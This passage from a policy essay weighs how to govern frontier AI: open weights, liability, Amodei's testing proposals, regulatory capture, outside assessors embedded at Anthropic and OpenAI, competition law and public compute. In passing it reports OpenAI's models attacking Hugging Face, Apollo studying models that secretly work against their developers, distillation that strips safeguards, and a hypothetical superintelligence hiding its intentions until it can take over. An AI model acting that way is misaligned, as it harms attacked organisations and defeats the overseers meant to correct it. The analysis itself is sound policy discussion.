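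American agencies accuse Z.ai, among other companies, of distillation. If Washington cut Z.ai off from American technology, it might be harder for the company to produce the next model that somebody in Hugging Face's position could use. Microsoft, Meta and others could supply an American replacement, but the best American open-weight model in December was about six months behind the leaders.

Hugging Face could at least identify its attacker. OpenAI is a wealthy American company and is helping to investigate. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to keep its records. If a foreign thief had attacked with a stolen model, the victim might never learn who did it and would probably have nobody to sue except the developer it was stolen from.

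### Would open weights help defenders?

Nvidia's open letter argued that openness helps defenders, which Amodei doubted. The attack on Hugging Face supports the letter's view on investigating attacks that have already happened, because defenders then need only a model that can read the evidence quickly.

Preventing an attack is harder. Suppose an attacker's model can find 20 flaws in a hospital's software, and the hospital's weaker model has an independent 90% chance of finding each one. Even if the hospital fixes every flaw it finds, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With a 99% chance of finding each flaw, this falls to 18%. A slightly weaker model can therefore leave the hospital exposed, which supports Howard's argument that defenders need the best models.

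Publishing the best model would give the hospital that 99% chance, but it would also give the model to attackers who didn't have it before. The result would depend on whether the hospital could find and fix its flaws before the attackers found them. Selective access gives the developer's chosen partners a head start, but it fails if a thief gets the weights, because the thief then has a model that most defenders lack.

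Liability may not provide a remedy. Mishcon de Reya asks whether a company that publishes a powerful model would be negligent if somebody used it for a large attack, and notes that there is no precedent. The publisher would at least be easier to find than the attacker. But if courts held publishers responsible, small developers might stop releasing models because they couldn't afford the risk, while large companies could insure themselves or fight the cases.

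Amodei's doubt is most persuasive for biology. A software company can write a fix and send it to customers within days, but after scientists published the genetic sequence of the covid virus in January 2020, it took about 11 months for the first vaccines to win approval in Western countries, and much longer to vaccinate most people. If a model helped both sides equally, an attacker with a new virus could do enormous harm before defenders caught up. Better models would still help defenders detect outbreaks and design treatments, but defenders would also need factories, trials and hospitals.

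Software also has more trouble telling good users from bad ones in biology. Anthropic's September report describes researchers using Claude to study compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that safeguards can't reliably tell what such people intend, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is to limit them to trusted users. Anthropic sells such access, so it benefits from this conclusion, but a non-profit developer would face the same problem.

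Vetting users works only while the developer keeps control of the model. Anthropic found that a model distilled from a frontier model could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the answers it was trained on contained little about those subjects, and that the original's safeguards did not carry over. If the distiller then published the weights, anyone could use the copy, including researchers Anthropic had turned away and people who wanted to make a poison.

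## Which arrangements keep the benefits of scale and reduce the harms?

If developers sell their strongest models only to vetted customers, a few companies decide who qualifies. Governments could accept that, inspect the companies, help their competitors, let developers publish their models, or pay for computers that many developers share. Each choice reduces some of the harms of concentration and makes others worse.

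| Arrangement | Innovation | Users' privacy | Theft | Gains from scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few closed firms, lightly regulated | Fast so far | Each company sets its own terms | Few targets, but too weak to stop the best state hackers | Kept |
| A few closed firms, with mandatory testing and inspection | Slower at the frontier; little change elsewhere if small developers are exempt | Little change | Harder, if the rules include security standards | Mostly kept |
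| Competition policy for chips, cloud and switching | Probably faster | Easier to leave for better terms | Slightly more likely if more firms reach the frontier | Kept, unless governments break up integrated firms |
| Open weights without testing | Faster for people who build on models; less reward for training them | Best for people who run their own model | Nothing left to steal | Developers recover less of their costs |
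| Open weights after testing | The same, except for models that fail | The same, except for models that fail | Matters only for models that fail | The same, except for models that fail |
| Shared public compute | More developers and more university research | Depends on who runs the computers | More holders to protect | Partly lost if each user trains its own model |
| One government-backed project | Few competing ideas | Worst, because the state may control the records | Better defences, but a much bigger prize | Training paid for once, but only one seller |

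Most of these entries are judgements, because frontier developers have worked mainly under light regulation and there is little evidence of how they would fare under anything else.

### Light regulation

The White House proposed a lightly regulated market in March 2026. According to *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026), which strongly criticises the plan, the framework urged Congress to override state AI laws, avoid creating a new regulator and shield developers from liability.

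Trump adviser David Sacks has argued for something similar, though he relies on liability. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes his September reply to Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had called for the industry to slow down. Sacks told them their two companies were the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. He thought they had commercial reasons to do so, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a company could face enormous product-liability claims if its model enabled a damaging cyberattack.

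Liability has an advantage over inspection because it costs a company little until its product harms somebody. But a company can't lose more than it owns. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that covid would cost the world economy $12.5 trillion by 2024. If a developer worth $1 trillion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a disaster that size, the expected harm is $12.5 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $1 billion. It therefore has too little reason to prevent the disaster. The White House framework would make this worse by reducing the liability that Sacks relies on.

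A leading company can slow down alone, as Sacks says, and Anthropic did so in November when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. A company that needed a year to fix a safety problem would probably lose its lead.

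### Amodei's plan

Amodei's proposals grew stricter during 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. He proposed that approved testers check every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for government-licensed private organisations. Officials could block a release only because of those dangers, and the law would include protections against political favouritism.

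The plan he published on 30 November would also place outside evaluators in the companies, with access like an employee's. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. The government could stop a company from training or releasing a model whose abilities had outgrown the company's safety measures.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes a plan under which federal law would set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. Companies that followed the rules could still be liable for harm if they had been careless. Mowshowitz supports the plan but doubts that risk reports and tests would have much force, because a company could write a report that met the rules without revealing much.

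Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders go further with a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. On the same day as Amodei's proposal, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers must prove their safeguards work before making models above an agreed level of intelligence.

Congress had passed none of this by 2 December (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September.

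### Is it regulatory capture?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb fixed compliance costs that small developers can't. If testing, audits and lawyers cost $10 million a year for each model, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its early 2026 rate, but almost a fifth of Z.ai's at its early 2025 rate. A business that customised 50 small models for different clients would pay $500 million a year if the rules covered each one. Sacks had this kind of business in mind when he warned about the "long tail" of small models.

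Exempting small developers removes much of the problem. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, has several tiers, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and have it audited every year. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need continuing assessment by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department.

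These limits are based on money, which is a poor guide to danger. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $4.5 billion, so the company could have missed the top tier that year even though American businesses spent more on its models than on any other company's. Limits based on compute become outdated because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. A small developer could eventually match a model that had needed testing and still stay below the limit.

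A capability threshold avoids both problems because it covers any model that can do certain dangerous things, whoever made it. A cheap first test could exempt most small developers. But a small developer would lose the exemption when it caught up with the leaders, which is when it would start to compete with them. That may be unavoidable, since a model's danger doesn't depend on how much money its maker has. A government could reduce the effect on competition by paying for the tests.

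Waiting for an assessor could hurt newcomers more than the fees would. If the wait were nine months, a company's model would be out of date before it went on sale. Amuse on X warns that a few approved assessors could become a bottleneck, though the FRONTIER Act would require a government auditor to report each year on whether there were enough.

The Civil Aeronautics Board is an example of regulatory capture. It decided which airlines could fly which routes in the US and approved no new major airline in 40 years, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Amodei's model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which checks whether aircraft are safe and doesn't protect airlines from competition. But Boeing and Airbus dominate the market for large passenger jets even with safety certification, so a regulator with a narrow job can still oversee a concentrated industry.

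Amodei said Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies, in reply to an earlier attack by Sacks (Fortune, 2026). His plan would restrict Anthropic more than a small competitor and keep companies liable for harm. But it would also restrict OpenAI and Google, so Anthropic would lose less ground to them than if it slowed down alone. An honest supporter of safety rules and a company seeking protection could both want this plan, so the details of the law matter more than Amodei's motives.

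Sacks also expects federal approval of models to lead to a "surveillance and censorship state", with regulators refusing to release models that express unwelcome opinions, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). The danger is real, but the government already has a version of this power. In June it forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market without a new law, and Sacks defended that decision. A bill that senators from both parties were negotiating would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court, which might restrain officials more than the current system does.

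Some researchers want to prepare for stricter rules without yet creating a regulator that approves models. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose giving the government more information about automated AI research and more expertise to judge it. One of their criteria is that a policy should avoid creating a new regulatory apparatus that could concentrate power in a few companies. Their approach has fewer drawbacks if the danger turns out to be small, but it wouldn't stop a dangerous release in the meantime.

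### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have let in outside assessors, on very different terms. Anthropic gave six people from METR office space, company computers and about the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story from October. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what was redacted.

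Anthropic is developing three levels of access for assessors. METR has the highest level and can publish without Anthropic's permission. Assessors at the middle level can too, but they see less. Those at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is at the lowest level.

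OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Altman had promised them "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements give them less:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.
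- METR is studying OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, but with a narrower scope than METR itself had recommended.
- Transluce is checking the company's own alignment tests, using models, documents and staff that OpenAI approved beforehand.
- Goodfire is examining the inside of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though it will also publish findings.

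Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list.

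An earlier investigation shows why time and access matter. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and another researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material to review that they gave much of the work to AI agents, whose analysis was often wrong or overconfident. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the account draws on the researchers' own statements.

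The greatest weakness of both arrangements is that the companies choose their assessors. Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR did publish the alarming finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That shows it will publish unwelcome findings, but it doesn't settle whether METR is independent, because the finding also supports Amodei's case for regulation. A report that lost Anthropic customers or delayed a release would be better evidence. If a regulator chose the assessors and charged the companies for them, the companies could not replace a critical one.

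Assessors have to see secrets to do their work, so each one is another person a thief could bribe or hack. Six assessors add little risk at a company with thousands of employees, but a law that brought several teams into every laboratory would also need to set security rules for them. Denying assessors access to customers' data protects users' privacy but could prevent them from finding some kinds of misuse.

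### Competition policy

Competition authorities could act on the companies that AI laboratories rely on, such as cloud providers. They could forbid a cloud company from giving its own models priority access to scarce chips, restrict exclusive deals, and make it cheaper for customers to change provider. If common technical standards cut the insurance company's switching cost from $50,000 to $10,000, its provider could raise its annual bill by only about $10,000 without losing the customer.

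Forcing companies to sell parts of their business could lose the gains from scale. In the example of chips and models, an integrated company charged customers $6, while two separate companies charged a total of $8. A rule that made the integrated company sell chips to rivals on fair terms would preserve that saving, but regulators would have to decide what counts as fair.

The enforcement record of 2025 and 2026 is mixed, and much of it concerns older markets:

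- In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, after finding that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He banned exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine and its Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He took into account that AI chatbots had begun to compete with search.
- In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg rejected the US government's claim that Meta had a social-media monopoly, because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube.
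- Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that it couldn't investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft's influence had not become control. In July it found that competition in cloud computing was not working well and recommended closer investigation of Amazon and Microsoft.
- In December 2025 Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp.

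The two American cases each took about five years, while AI developers can lose a lead in months. The Italian order took effect much sooner because the authority used emergency powers instead of waiting for a final decision. Rules set in advance may also suit the industry better than lawsuits. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers leave and bans switching charges from January 2027.

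Mehta's order illustrates a trade-off between competition and privacy. Search data can help a competitor build a better product, but the users whose searches produced it never chose to deal with that competitor, so he required privacy safeguards. Making it easier for customers to switch providers carries less privacy risk, because they decide where their data goes.

Competition law can also hinder safety. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to slow down together, a court might treat the agreement as two competitors restricting output. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises companies on this problem. A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid it, because the companies would not need an agreement. An exemption that let them negotiate the pace would be more dangerous for customers, since an agreement to release fewer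 models could also keep prices high.

### Open weights and Alexander's case for waiting

The companies behind July's open-weights letter want few restrictions on publishing models, while Amodei wants them tested first. The blogger Scott Alexander expects open-weight AI to be banned eventually, but thinks people worried about AI safety should not campaign for a ban before such models have caused serious harm (*Open Questions On Open Weights*, Astral Codex Ten, August).

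Alexander values open weights because they let people own their AI. He acknowledges that anyone can retrain a published model for hacking, but he thinks governments rarely act on a predicted disaster and usually act forcefully after a small one. He therefore argues that safety campaigners should save their political influence for dangers where acting after the first disaster would be too late, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it can take over.

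He puts hacking in the other group. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with open models, but he expects governments to step in long before the internet collapses. He makes a similar argument about bioterrorism. The typical attack by a non-state group has killed nobody, and AI would make attackers twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly. A small AI-assisted attack would then prompt governments to act.

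The main weakness, which Alexander partly concedes, is that the first harm might be too large. Bioterrorism is rare and AI improves quickly, so there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. Going from making attacks twice as deadly to a thousand times as deadly takes about nine doublings, or three years if AI's help doubled every four months. With an average of one attempt every two years, the chance of no attempt in that time would be about 22%. If the help doubled every two months, the period would be 18 months and the chance about 47%. Alexander replies that AI would probably also make attacks more frequent, and that hacking alone would alarm governments enough.

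The warning might also come too late for other reasons. Investigators might not learn that an attacker had used an open model, because no company would have a record of the prompts. A ban could stop American developers from publishing the next model, but people would still have their copies of earlier ones, and developers in China would not be bound by it. Alexander also assumes that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, which would give defenders time to prepare, but Raschka estimated in December that the lead was about three months.

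The case for allowing publication of model weights is much stronger for models that can't help much with biological weapons. Banning their publication would give up benefits, including the privacy of running a model at home, to prevent harms that society can probably recover from. Testing before publication could separate these models from the dangerous ones. Testers would have to remove a model's safeguards first, since anyone who downloaded it could do the same.

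Under that test, an open model with dangerous abilities would fail where a closed model with the same abilities might pass, because the closed model's developer can block harmful requests. The Townhall article on capture therefore calls Meta the company most exposed to federal approval. The difference in treatment is justified if a closed developer can prevent theft of its weights. If the leading laboratories can't keep out the best state hackers, testers should count the risk of theft against closed models too.

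### Public compute and a single project

Governments can also make concentration less harmful by funding computing power. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would raise 20 billion euros for four or five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. India already rents out chips at low prices, and a Swiss consortium has trained an open model on public supercomputers.

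Public compute on this scale is far too small to match the leaders. Anthropic's compute deals to 2036 are worth more than $780 billion. But public compute could run models that universities and small firms can't run themselves. One gigafactory could in theory run about 1,500 copies of Kimi K3 at once, with 64 chips per copy, the minimum Mozilla recommends. Researchers could keep an exact version of a model for as long as they needed it and study its internal workings. The benefit to research is therefore more certain than the effect on competition at the frontier.

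Public compute would keep the gains from scale only if its users shared training runs. Privacy would depend on who ran the data centre. A university that sent patients' records to a public data centre would keep them from the AI companies, but a government body could then read them unless the centre used strong technical protections.

Some people want to go much further and build the best model in a single national project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. A single project would avoid duplicate training runs and have better defences, but those defences might not make up for the extra attacks it attracted.

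The project would also remove the competition that has pushed prices down and improved models. Researchers who disagreed with its methods would have nowhere else to try their own at the same scale. This arrangement would be the easiest for a government that wanted to watch its citizens, because there would be no company to refuse, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, and users who wanted to leave would have no other supplier. Courts and lawmakers could still restrain the project, but only if they knew what it was doing, and governments tend to keep such projects secret.

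If the government set security rules for several separate laboratories, it could later relax any that proved too strict. Splitting up a national project would be harder because its staff, computers and best model would all be in one place, and the officials who controlled them might not want to give them up.
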